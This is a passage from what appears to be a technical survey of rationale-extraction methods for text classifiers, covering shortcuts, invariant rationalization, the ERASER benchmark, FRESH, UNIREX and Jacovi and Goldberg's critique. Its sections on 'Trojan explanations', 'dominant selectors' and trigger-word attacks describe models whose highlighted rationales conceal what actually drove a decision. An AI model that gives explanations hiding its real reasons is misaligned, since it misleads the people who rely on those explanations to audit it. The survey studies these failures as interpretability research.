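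The 2016 design selected planted marks in 78.2% of the test reviews and was 72.3% accurate, while invariant rationalization never selected them and was 87.1% accurate. Chang and colleagues excluded the method with a predictor that reads the leftover text because it would obviously have put all the marks in the rationale.

For the beer reviews, they used a linear formula like that of Lei and colleagues, but kept the correlated reviews instead of removing them. The quarter of the reviews whose ratings the formula predicted best became one environment, and the next quarter became the other. The validation reviews came from the remaining half, where the correlations are weaker. With rationales of 20 consecutive words, the results were:

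| Method | Appearance, accuracy | Appearance, F1 | Smell, accuracy | Smell, F1 | Palate, accuracy | Palate, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 77.7% | 12.3 | 78.9% | 34.3 | 77.1% | 21.6 |
| With leftover predictor | 82.6% | 14.5 | 83.0% | 35.8 | 79.8% | 22.6 |
| Invariant rationalization | 81.3% | 53.5 | 81.9% | 42.6 | 80.5% | 48.0 |

F1 here measures how much a rationale overlaps with the text humans marked. For appearance, the most accurate method had an F1 of 14.5, while the invariant method had by far the best rationales but was slightly less accurate. Choosing between them by accuracy would have selected the method with worse rationales, even though the validation reviews had weaker correlations than the training reviews. The invariant method was not always better. With ten-word rationales for smell, its F1 was 32.4, against 32.6 for the method with the leftover predictor.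 In a separate test, crowd workers read only the rationale and guessed which aspect it was about. They did best with the invariant rationales at every length.

### What the environments have to provide

The method works only if the shortcut's relation to the label differs between environments. If the planted marks had agreed with the label 80% of the time in both, the two predictors would have had the same loss of 0.72 bits, and the extractor would not have been penalized for selecting the marks. The real reason must also relate to the label in the same way in every environment. If fans of one brewery rate a given smell more generously than other drinkers do, knowing the brand improves predictions made from the smell words, and the extractor is penalized for selecting them even though they are the right rationale.

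The beer reviews could be divided into environments only because reviewers had rated the other aspects separately. Lei and colleagues needed the same ratings to remove the correlations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, object that dividing the data requires strong prior knowledge and addresses only the shortcuts someone had in mind when dividing it. They cite a theoretical result that hardly any division can eliminate all shortcuts. Chang and colleagues suggest using the brand as an environment, which would not require ratings of other aspects, but they did not test this.

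### Rewriting the reviews

Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, change the training data rather than the criterion. They first train an ordinary extractor and predictor. A language model then replaces each rationale with text that fits the opposite label, and the new review gets that label. For example, *This beer smells great. It tastes terrific* becomes *This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific*, labeled negative for smell. With both versions in the training data, *tastes terrific* occurs equally often under both labels and no longer predicts the smell rating.

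This depends on the first extractor having selected the right words. If it selected the taste words, the rewriting weakens the real evidence and preserves the shortcut. Suppose that smell words and taste words each agree with the rating 90% of the time, and that the extractor selects the wrong part in a share α of the reviews. After augmentation, the agreement is

- 0.5α + 0.9(1 − α) for the smell words
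- 0.5(1 − α) + 0.9α for the taste words

With α = 0.2, the smell words match the label 82% of the time and the taste words 58%, so the smell words are clearly the better predictor for the next extractor to select. With α = 0.6, the smell words match 66% of the time and the taste words 74%, so the augmentation has made the shortcut the better predictor. Plyler and colleagues derive the same limit of 50% for equally informative parts. By their calculation, the method tolerates more errors when the shortcut is stronger, because there is more information for it to remove. But an extractor trained for accuracy is also more likely to select a strong shortcut, so the starting error rate may be too high in the cases where the method is most needed.

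They measured the precision of the selected words against human marks, with a selection rate of 10%:

| Data | Precision, original data | Precision, augmented | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, correlated reviews | 56.3% | 67.8% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Smell, correlated reviews | 45.4% | 61.8% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Palate, correlated reviews | 35.0% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
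| Appearance, less correlated reviews | 86.9% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| Hotel location | 26.1% | 39.8% | 78.2% | 78.1% |

In the correlated reviews, the rationales for appearance and palate improved while accuracy fell. Giving up the shortcut lowered accuracy because the reviews used to measure it contained the same correlations. As a control, the team rewrote rationales without changing the label. This lowered precision on all three correlated aspects, so the gains there did not come simply from having more data. However, the results varied considerably between runs, and some runs on the original data produced extractors that barely worked.

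Plyler and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure, since a better extractor should produce better rewrites. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) does this, but rewrites only the 10% of reviews with the lowest prediction errors. In a small trial on palate reviews, the model had failed to learn when every review was rewritten.

### Adjusting for a hidden common cause

Yue and colleagues attribute shortcuts to a *confounder*, a common cause of two things that makes them correlated. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with beer brands, half of which are good. Taste and smell each match the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell rating matches the smell 90% of the time. A beer that tastes good then has a 75.6% chance of a good smell rating, although taste has no effect on smell.

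*Backdoor adjustment* removes this correlation by computing the prediction separately for each value of the confounder, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each value is. A beer from a good brand has an 82% chance of a good smell rating and a beer from a bad brand has an 18% chance, regardless of taste. The average is 50% whether the taste is good or bad, so taste no longer predicts the smell rating.

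The calculation requires knowing the brand, but Yue and colleagues assume that the real confounder is unobserved, so they use the possible labels in its place. Their extractor learns a vector for each label, weights each vector by the label's frequency and its similarity to the current word, and adds the result to the word's representation. The predictor makes a similar adjustment, because a selection rate higher than the length of the real rationale lets in shortcut words. The method needs no environments, but it substitutes labels for the real confounder, and the argument for exact adjustment does not carry over to this approximation, so the support for the method is mainly empirical.

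On beer reviews with their natural correlations, the method had a higher F1 for overlap with human rationales, averaged over the three aspects, than invariant rationalization at each of three selection rates. Its rationales got worse when the researchers replaced the true label frequencies (about 20 positive reviews for each negative one on appearance) with equal ones. In the legal task, the method predicted charges with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for invariant rationalization.

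### Deleting one word at a time

In *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reward the extractor for selecting words that the prediction depends on. During training, they sample some of the selected words, delete each in turn, and measure how far the predicted probability of the correct label falls. If the predictor gives the correct label, "positive", a probability of 0.90 for *pleasant ruby color* and 0.60 without *pleasant*, then *pleasant* scores 0.30. If deleting *ruby* lowers the probability only to 0.88, *ruby* scores 0.02. A word scores zero if deleting it raises the probability. The extractor's loss falls as the average of log(1 + score) rises.

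Zhang and colleagues prove that the score is a lower bound on the probability that selecting the word is both necessary and sufficient for the label. The proof assumes, among other things, that the text contains all the relevant information. But they calculate the score from the predictor's own probabilities, so a planted comma that raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.80 scores 0.30, the same as *pleasant*. The score does discourage redundancy, because deleting a word changes little when another selected word carries the same information. In a simulation with two real causes and a noisy copy of one of them, the two real causes together scored highest. However, the score still favors selecting a shortcut when the predictor relies on nothing else.

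### Results when other researchers ran the methods

Zhang and colleagues planted commas and full stops in beer reviews, this time in agreement with the label 80% of the time, and left the test reviews unchanged. They compared several methods, all built on BERT. One was *FR*, a 2022 method in which the extractor and predictor share part of their network, designed against codes and not against shortcuts. The table gives the share of planted marks that each method selected, along with accuracy and F1 on the test reviews:

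| Method | Smell, marks selected | Smell, accuracy | Smell, F1 | Palate, marks selected | Palate, accuracy | Palate, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 97.4% | 79.0% | 18.4 | 55.7% | 72.0% | 18.6 |
| Invariant rationalization | 40.3% | 84.0% | 27.9 | 7.2% | 76.5% | 22.5 |
| *FR* | 41.2% | 84.5% | 27.0 | 11.6% | 76.2% | 21.7 |
| *FR*, half the training | – | 78.0% | 39.0 | – | 76.3% | 32.6 |
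| Zhang and colleagues | 37.9% | 85.0% | 37.8 | 3.0% | 73.0% | 23.8 |

Invariant rationalization avoided every planted mark in its original test, but in this one it selected 40% of them for the smell aspect. The reviews lacked ratings for the other aspects, so the researchers had to estimate them before dividing the data into environments. They also planted the marks at a single rate, so the environments apparently lacked the one difference that would have exposed the marks.

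Halving the training of *FR* raised its F1 above that of the new method on both aspects. A lower learning rate raised its F1 for smell to 42.7 but reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 65.3%. Anyone tuning *FR* for accuracy would have rejected this setting, even though it gave better rationales. These results, which Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix, make it hard to credit the new method's lead in the main comparison to its causal term.

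On the naturally correlated beer reviews, the F1 scores at selection rates of about 20% were:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 design | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| HardKuma | 67.0 | 44.5 | 17.7 |
| Invariant rationalization | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| Backdoor adjustment | 68.6 | 52.8 | 36.4 |
| *FR* | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 |

Yue and colleagues produced the first four rows. HardKuma, which has no defense against shortcuts, outperformed invariant rationalization on two of the three aspects. Liu and colleagues added *FR*, which beat backdoor adjustment in eight of nine combinations of aspect and selection rate. They copied the other figures instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. Still, the methods designed against shortcuts have no clear lead over one designed for another purpose. Neither comparison includes the augmentation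 by Plyler and colleagues.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) classifies invariant rationalization, backdoor adjustment and the deletion score as penalties added to the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, and considers whether to abandon the criterion itself. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes a separate problem in which the extractor's selections can create misleading correlations even in clean data.

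A model does not necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. For example, the word *never* is associated with contradiction in a collection of sentence pairs, but a classifier trained on those pairs may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically tests whether classifiers rely on such patterns. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text. The method uses statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label in two separate samples. A language model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten patterns in the sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine and the similar model RoBERTa on six. On film-review sentiment, the method found no pattern that the classifiers relied on.

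Such a procedure could help find shortcuts that no one has rated or thought of, and perhaps help build environments in which they vary. However, Ravuru and Srivastava tested only classifiers that read the full text. A compact shortcut is more useful to an extractor that can pass on only a tenth of the words, so their sentiment result may not hold for rationales.

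## 2020: benchmarks for rationales, and how accuracy compares with rationale quality

Researchers had tested rationale methods on different data, with different scores and selection rates, so their results were hard to compare. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with human-marked rationales in a common format and proposed standard scores for plausibility and faithfulness. The benchmark appeared at a conference in 2020, and later work still uses its scores.

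### Seven datasets and two formulas

The datasets cover film reviews, factual claims, reading comprehension, yes-or-no questions, commonsense questions, the results of medical trials, and pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other. Texts average 16 words in the sentence pairs and 4,761 in the articles on medical trials. Some of the original annotators had marked only enough evidence to justify the label, so any further evidence an extractor found would count as a mistake. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive annotations for parts of the test data.

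They also measured how well individual annotators matched the majority. The F1 was 62 for yes-or-no questions, 80 for film reviews and 87 for factual claims. An extractor whose overlap with human rationales had an F1 of 60 would be close to human agreement on the yes-or-no questions but far below it on the factual claims.

The two faithfulness scores measure how much a prediction changes when words are missing. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier gives its predicted label for the text x, r the rationale, and x \ r the text without the rationale. Then

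comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it weakens the prediction. It has *low* sufficiency, because the score measures how much probability is lost when only the rationale remains. Suppose a classifier gives the beer review from the first section a probability of 0.92 for a positive appearance rating:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
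|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pleasant ruby color* | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| *aroma of caramel* | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

By both scores, this classifier relied on the phrase about color. For methods that give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few words, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

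### What the scores leave open

Matching human marks tests plausibility, and the benchmark's results show that this test can rank methods differently than the faithfulness scores do. The table compares three ways of ranking words in film reviews, all applied to the same classifier. LIME scores words by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier. The match with human marks is scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the marked words are nearer the top of the ranking.

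| Ranking | Match with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, while LIME did best on both faithfulness scores despite matching the human marks hardly better than a random ranking.

The faithfulness scores can be hard to interpret because computing them involves deleting words and giving the rest to a classifier trained only on whole texts. The predicted probability may fall because evidence is missing or just because the input is unlike the training texts. On the medical trials, the words that gradients ranked highest had a sufficiency of −0.138, meaning the classifier was more confident given fragments than the whole article. Removing distracting text could explain this, but so could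 erratic behavior on unfamiliar input. On the sentence pairs, random words preserved the prediction better than the words with the highest attention, with sufficiency scores of 0.487 and 0.583 respectively (lower is better).

One remedy is to train a new classifier on texts with the words already deleted, so that it is tested on the kind of text it was trained on. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that does this, but theirs reuses the existing classifier. A retrained classifier may learn to use evidence that the original did not use, in which case the result shows what information the remaining words contain, not what the original classifier used.

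DeYoung and colleagues report no faithfulness scores for models with a separate extractor and predictor. They consider such models faithful by design, since the predictor's input is known, and compare only how much the models' rationales overlap with those marked by humans. A model that encodes the label in its choice of words would therefore pass as faithful. Only a low overlap might raise suspicion, and tests designed to detect such encoding came later.

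### Training in separate steps

The four researchers who had disagreed about attention in 2019 worked together the following year on an alternative to joint training. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, introduced a method called FRESH, which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts.
2. Score the importance of each word to this classifier, for example with gradients or attention, and mark the highest-scoring words.
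3. Train an extractor to predict these marks.
4. Train a new predictor on the extracted words alone.

FRESH doesn't need to pass gradients through the mask, so it needs neither REINFORCE nor an approximation to it. Jain and colleagues report that it was easier to train than the joint designs and predicted better. The importance scores do not have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the guarantee covers only what the new predictor receives. The extractor gets no feedback from the predictor, so the two cannot develop a code together during training.

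However, the first classifier processes the whole text, and its prediction can influence which words get high scores. Suppose a review praises a beer's color and criticizes its foam, and the scores favor whichever words support the prediction. If the extractor learns this pattern, selecting only the praise reveals that the first classifier predicted a positive review. The new predictor can then be right without weighing the praise against the criticism. The rationale also explains only the new predictor, not the original classifier, which is often more accurate.

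### Training for three goals at once

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, attribute the lower accuracy of two-network designs to hiding most of the input from the predictor. In their method the classifier reads the whole text, while an extractor scores its words. The loss combines accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility:

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus

L_task is the classifier's cross-entropy, L_plaus is the extractor's error in predicting human marks, and the α's are weights that the user chooses. The other two terms turn the benchmark's faithfulness scores into losses. With CE for cross-entropy and k for a margin, they are

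L_comp = max(−k, CE(full text) − CE(text without rationale)) + k

L_suff = max(−k, CE(rationale alone) − CE(full text)) + k

Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9 given the full text, 0.5 without the rationale and 0.8 given the rationale alone. The cross-entropies are 0.15, 1.00 and 0.32 bits. With a margin of 0.1, L_comp is zero, because removing the rationale raises the cross-entropy by more than the margin. L_suff is 0.32 - 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.27, so training still favors a better prediction from the rationale alone.

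Selecting the top-scoring words blocks the gradient here too. When the extractor and classifier are separate networks, the faithfulness terms therefore change only the classifier, and the extractor learns only from the words people marked. Faithfulness improves because the classifier learns to depend on the words the extractor highlights. In another version, the two share most of their layers, and all the terms affect the shared layers.

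On five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite score. People also judged its rationales more plausible than other methods' rationales. For each measure, the composite gives the worst method 0 and the best method 1, then averages over the three goals. Accuracies of 90%, 91% and 94% become 0, 0.25 and 1, but so do accuracies of 60%, 65% and 80%. The composite therefore does not show how many points of accuracy a method lost in gaining faithfulness. UNIREX also trains on nearly the same quantities that the test measures, so high faithfulness scores are expected.

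However, UNIREX cannot guarantee that unselected words have no effect on the prediction, because its classifier reads them all. Its plausibility term also requires rationales marked by people, although Chan and colleagues report that a small number is enough.

### The cost of hiding text

Two different effects are easy to confuse when a model with good rationales predicts less accurately. A predictor may do worse because a few words, however well chosen, contain less evidence than the whole text. Separately, accuracy may fail to distinguish a good selection from a bad one of the same length. The benchmark contains evidence on both. DeYoung and colleagues trained the 2016 design with BERT, once in the usual way and once with human marks as additional training data, and also trained a classifier on the full text. The prediction scores below are accuracy for the commonsense questions and F1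 for the predicted labels elsewhere:

| Task | Full text, prediction | No marks, prediction | No marks, overlap F1 | With marks, prediction | With marks, overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 97.0 | 92.0 | 32.2 | 91.4 | 28.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 96.0 | 90.3 | 37.9 | 91.7 | 69.2 |
| Factual claims | 87.0 | 71.8 | 0 | 71.9 | 23.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0 | 65.5 | 45.6 |
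| Commonsense questions | 48.7 | 47.6 | 0 | 47.7 | 33.1 |

On factual claims, the 2016 design scored 15 points below the full-text classifier, but hiding text does not have to lower the score that much. A model that learned from human marks to select evidence sentences, with a separately trained predictor, scored 87.7 with an overlap of 81.2. One or two well-chosen sentences were evidently as useful as the whole passage. In film reviews, the evidence is spread over hundreds of words, and none of the models that selected text came within five points of the full-text score.

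Training with marks improved the selection much more than the prediction. For reading comprehension, overlap rose from 0 to 45.6 while prediction improved by 0.7 points. For sentence pairs, overlap rose by 31 points and prediction by 1.4. An overlap of zero can mean that the extractor selected nothing, and DeYoung and colleagues attribute two of the three zeros to failed training, a failure that barely showed in the prediction scores.

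*Breaking Free from MMI* offers one explanation for why an accurate model can extract an incomplete rationale. Its experiment took the words that people had marked in beer reviews and replaced some with random words from the same review. A trained predictor's accuracy rose with the share of marked words, but more slowly above about 60%. If *the food is delicious* settles the label, adding *and I like it very much* completes the rationale but hardly helps the prediction. Training for accuracy then does little to make the extractor select the rest.

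### Published results for the 2016 design

Later papers used the 2016 design as a baseline, with positive and negative labels. Some of the most accurate versions have the worst overlap with human marks:

| Data | Networks | Selection rate | Accuracy | F1 | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | Recurrent | 10.1% | 79.7% | 48.8 | *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* |
| Beer appearance | Recurrent | 19.8% | 86.3% | 72.1 | *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* |
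| Beer appearance | BERT, penalty for scattered words | 10% | 91.5% | 25.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Beer appearance | BERT, no such penalty | 10% | 91.0% | 20.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hotel cleanliness | Recurrent | 10.5% | 96.0% | 31.6 | *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* |
| Hotel cleanliness | Recurrent | 15.3% | 97.2% | 35.6 | *Breaking Free from MMI* |

At a selection rate of about 10%, BERT has 12 points higher accuracy than the small recurrent networks and half the overlap with the text people marked, but the two results come from different data. The recurrent networks were trained in a single run on 33,782 reviews averaging 141 words. Zhang and colleagues kept only short reviews, averaging 89 words, trained on 15,932 of them and tested on 200. The accuracies are not directly comparable, because shorter reviews may be easier to classify. The drop in overlap is harder to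 attribute to the data, because people had marked similar shares of the text in both cases (18.5% and 19.2%).

Those shares also limit F1. If people marked 18.5% of the words and the extractor selects 10.1%, it can find only 55% of the marked words even if every word it selects is one that people marked, for an F1 of about 71. The limit for the BERT models is about 69. Much of the rise from 48.8 to 72.1 between the first two rows may therefore come from the higher selection rate.

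Later papers reprint different F1 scores for BERT because Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment both with and without the penalty. *Breaking Free from MMI* reprints 25.2, while *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, by largely the same researchers, reprints 20.0. Without the penalty, precision was 48.7% and recall only 11.7%, which suggests that the model selected closer to 5% of the words than 10%. The result with the penalty is therefore more comparable to those of the recurrent networks, which also had a penalty.

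Hotel cleanliness is a clearer case of high accuracy with poor rationales. The model predicted the rating correctly 97.2% of the time, but people had marked only 28.1% of the words it selected. That is about three times what random selection would achieve, since people marked 8.9% of the text. The model can probably predict the cleanliness rating from general praise or complaints, without using the words about cleanliness.

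Overlap scores can miss failures too. Of the 936 beer reviews with marks for appearance in the recurrent experiment, 923 are positive, so an extractor that selected sensible words from the positive reviews and a hyphen from every negative one would lose almost no F1.

Comparing methods within a single experiment avoids the differences in data. Zhang and colleagues tested six BERT-based methods on appearance, using the penalty for scattered words. Accuracy ranged from 91.0% to 93.8%, a difference of fewer than six test reviews, while F1 ranged from 25.2 to 39.0. The most accurate method ranked fourth for F1, and the least accurate ranked second. Lower learning rates for *FR* had much the same effect here as in the test with planted punctuation. Across two settings for each of three aspects, F1 rose in all six cases and accuracy fell in five. In the sixth case, for palate, both rose.

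### Rationales under attack

If an extractor passes on only relevant text, it might protect the predictor from misleading additions. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a misleading sentence into each passage. One of their models was the information-bottleneck design by Paranjape and colleagues, which they trained with and without human marks. The results for factual claims, with the sentence inserted at the start, were:

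| Measure | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy under attack | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| Passages where it selected the real evidence | 66% | 88% |
| Passages where it selected the inserted sentence | 56% | 89% |
| Accuracy when it selected the evidence but not the inserted sentence | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| Accuracy when it selected the inserted sentence but not the evidence | 73.6% | 74.1% |

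Accuracy stayed high on passages where the extractor left out the inserted sentence, so selection can protect the predictor. But training on human marks made the extractor more likely to select both the real evidence and the inserted sentence that imitated it. The model trained with marks was still more accurate under attack than the one trained without them, though its accuracy fell slightly more (5.3 points versus 4.8). In reading comprehension, the marks raised both the score for finding real evidence, from 15.8 to 36.1, and the score for selecting inserted text, from 35.8 to 58.7. Measuring overlap on unaltered passages would have shown only the improvement in finding real evidence.

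An attack can also change the rationale without changing the prediction. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes a search for trigger words that do this when added to a text. Under attack, the models tended to select trivial words or shortcuts but still predicted the same label. Training on altered examples, a common way to make predictions more robust, did not make the rationales significantly more stable on film reviews and reading comprehension.

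## 2020 to 2022: the case that visible selection does not explain a decision

DeYoung and colleagues treated models with a separate extractor and predictor as faithful by design, because anyone can see exactly what the predictor received. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a rationale can still mislead even when it is the predictor's only input, because people who see highlighted words also make assumptions about why the model highlighted them.

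### What people take a highlight to mean

The argument draws on research into how people explain behavior to one another. They name a cause and also attribute a purpose, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People do this so readily that participants in a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel attributed intentions and emotions to animated geometric shapes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect people to do the same when they look at a model's rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg object to the word "rationale" partly because it suggests human reasons that the model may not have.

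They think people will read a highlight as either a summary or evidence. A summary picks out the important parts of a text before any decision, and the predictor then decides from those parts. Evidence supports a decision that has already been made. Someone who takes the highlight for a summary can dispute a decision by pointing to an important passage that the model did not select. A developer can work out whether an error came from selecting the wrong text or from making the wrong prediction from the right text. Neither use works if the extractor has already made the decision.

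The text selected by the 2016 design looks like a summary made before any decision, but the extractor learns from the labels and can decide on one before it selects the text. The design also doesn't guarantee that the text is evidence for an earlier decision, because formally the only decision is the one the predictor makes at the end. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want explanations that are *aligned* as well as faithful, meaning that the model works in the way people assume when they see the explanation. More convincing rationales would not solve the problem, because persuading someone that a decision was right does not help them understand it, especially when it was wrong.

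### Trojan explanations

A *Trojan explanation* carries information in a form that readers do not expect. The positions of the selected words can reveal the label, as in the code that selects the first or last word, and so can superficial features of the selected text, such as the number of capital letters. An extractor can also signal one class by leaving out all evidence for the others. When sorting news stories, for example, a rationale with nothing about sports, business or science could mean "world news" by default.

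Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signals in the positions by training a recurrent network to predict each model's decisions from the mask alone, a list of zeros and ones without any words. The table shows how often the network was right. FRESH trains the extractor and predictor in separate steps, and a dash means training failed.

| Data | Chance | 2016 design | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
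| Film sentences (SST-2) | 50.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| News stories (AGNews) | 25.0% | 41.4% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0% | 69.1% | – | 54.2% |
| Medical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | – | 38.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 5.0% | – | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | – | 58.4% |

On the film sentences and news stories, FRESH's masks revealed less than those of the jointly trained models, but they revealed more on the medical trials and newsgroup posts. Separate training therefore does not reliably remove the signal.

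The signal is also weak. If a model's decisions are evenly split between two classes, a mask that perfectly encoded the decision would carry one bit about it. An accuracy of 59.7% implies that the mask carries at least 0.03 bits, and 69.1% implies at least 0.11 bits.

Jacovi and Goldberg say the result does not prove that the predictor uses the signal, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. The mask can help predict the label even if the extractor chooses words only for their meaning. Suppose it selects every word that expresses an opinion, and that 60% of negative sentences but only 40% of positive ones contain more than two such words. Counting the selected words then identifies the label 60% of the time, even if the predictor relies only on what the words mean. The chance figures also assume that the model predicts every class equally often. If it favors one class, always guessing that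 class beats chance without any information from the mask. Proving that the predictor uses the signal would require changing the pattern of selected words and observing the effect on the predictor's output.

A second test tried to predict the model's decision using only the rationale's punctuation marks, capital letters and length. For the 2016 design on IMDB, these counts predicted the decision correctly 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full review. The rationale did better than the full text in every comparison, though sometimes by only a percentage point. Selection must have added this information, but that could happen even if the extractor were only picking out the relevant sentences.

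### The film review about Iran

A rationale can mislead without any code. In what Jacovi and Goldberg call a *dominant selector*, the extractor decides on the basis of one part of the text and then passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same decision. They imagine this review:

> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

Suppose *Iran* is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data. *Disappointed* is a weaker sign, because people also write "not disappointed". The extractor has learned to imitate rationales marked by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It can still use *Iran* to decide that the review is negative, and then select *disappointed*. The predictor receives that word and wrongly labels the review negative. If *Hawaii* replaced *Iran*, the prediction would change to positive.

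An example with invented numbers shows why the predictor learns to rely on this. Suppose that 70% of reviews containing *disappointed* are negative, but 90% of those that also mention Iran are. If the extractor selects *disappointed* only in the second group, the predictor will be right 90% of the time when it treats the word as negative. The extractor's choice makes the weaker word as informative as the stronger one.

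Most reviewers would accept this rationale. *Disappointed* does express a complaint, an annotator might well mark it, and a developer would conclude that the model had merely given one word too much weight. The leftover predictor from 2019 could help, because *Iran* remains in the unselected text and still predicts the label. But training on human marks would continue to discourage the extractor from selecting *Iran*.

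Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine two models that classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word *nice*, while the other selects several of the reviewer's points. The first rationale doesn't show whether the product's sturdiness played a part in the decision, because the extractor may have used information about sturdiness before it chose *nice*. The second seems more informative, but its extractor could also have made the decision before selecting the text.

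### Predicting first and selecting afterwards

The alternative that Jacovi and Goldberg propose, *predict-select-verify*, reverses the order:

1. The predictor f reads the full text x and returns a label, f(x).
2. The extractor selects a mask m.
3. The predictor reads only the selected words. The rationale is valid only if f(m ∘ x) is the same label as f(x).

The extractor can no longer influence the decision, because the predictor has already made it. Accuracy doesn't fall either, whereas the 2016 design's error on one set of film reviews was 160% higher than that of a classifier that read the full text.

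The third step guarantees only that the selected words lead to the same label by themselves, not that they were the reason for the original decision. Suppose the predictor reads the whole review about Iran and calls it negative because of *Iran*. The extractor can still select *disappointed*, which also leads to "negative" by itself, so the rationale passes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not promise that a rationale will include everything the predictor used. A rationale is evidence for the decision, but a user who takes it for the cause will be misled.

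A selection of words can preserve a model's prediction even when it is meaningless to people. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes an experiment that removed unimportant words one at a time for as long as the prediction stayed the same. Many texts shrank to one or two words that made no sense to people, but the model remained as confident as before.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask why the model chose one label *rather than another*. The user names the expected label and selects words that seem to support it. If the predictor does not give that label for those words, the user learns that the words affect the predictor differently than expected. If the predictor does give the expected label, a search finds the shortest addition to those words that restores the original label.

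In an automated version of this procedure, Jacovi and Goldberg examined a news story about a fault in Siemens cellphones that a model had classified as science and technology instead of business. Without the headline, the model classified the story as business. Adding *Siemens*, *Cell* or *Users* from the headline was enough to switch the label back to science and technology, so a developer would know which words to investigate. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrated the method on examples like this one but did not measure how much it helps users.

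### A black box behind the extractor

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng and colleagues also trace the problem to an extractor that nobody understands. Their counterexample starts with an ordinary black-box classifier that reads the whole text and labels it positive or negative. A simple rule selects the first word of a text labeled positive or the first two words of one labeled negative. A predictor trained on these selections learns to repeat the black box's decisions. The combined model can be as accurate as the black box, but it is just as opaque.

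Such rationales would look suspicious, so Zheng and colleagues change the rule to select the three most positive words if the black box's decision is "positive" and the three most negative if it is "negative". Suppose a review calls a beer *pleasant*, *brilliant*, *fragrant*, *flat*, *sour* and *watery*. The rationale will be the first three words or the last three, depending on the decision. Either will look reasonable without showing how the black box weighed the good points against the bad ones.

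In the last step, a single network learns to imitate the black box and the rule together. This network has the same form as any other extractor. Zheng and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible extractor could learn this behavior during ordinary training. A user who does not know how the extractor chose the words is then no better off than one who accepts a black box's prediction on trust.

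They compare the rationale with the list of numbers that the last layer of an image classifier uses to make its prediction. Similar images get similar lists, but people rarely treat the list as an explanation, because the layers that compute it are a black box. The comparison is fair for the extractor, but it leaves out that a person can read the words in a rationale and judge whether they support the label, which is an advantage over a list of numbers.

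### Synonyms that change the rationale

Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable trained extractors are. They trained the 2016 design and HardKuma to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym. Each replacement had to be among 30 words that BERT proposed to fit the sentence and be listed as a synonym in a dictionary database. Five graduate students checked 100 of the altered sentences and judged that 91 had kept their sentiment, and that the original rationale still supported the prediction in all 91.

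The researchers counted only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged:

| Measure | 2016 design | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Selection rate | 23.1% | 24.9% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 22.6% | 33.5% |
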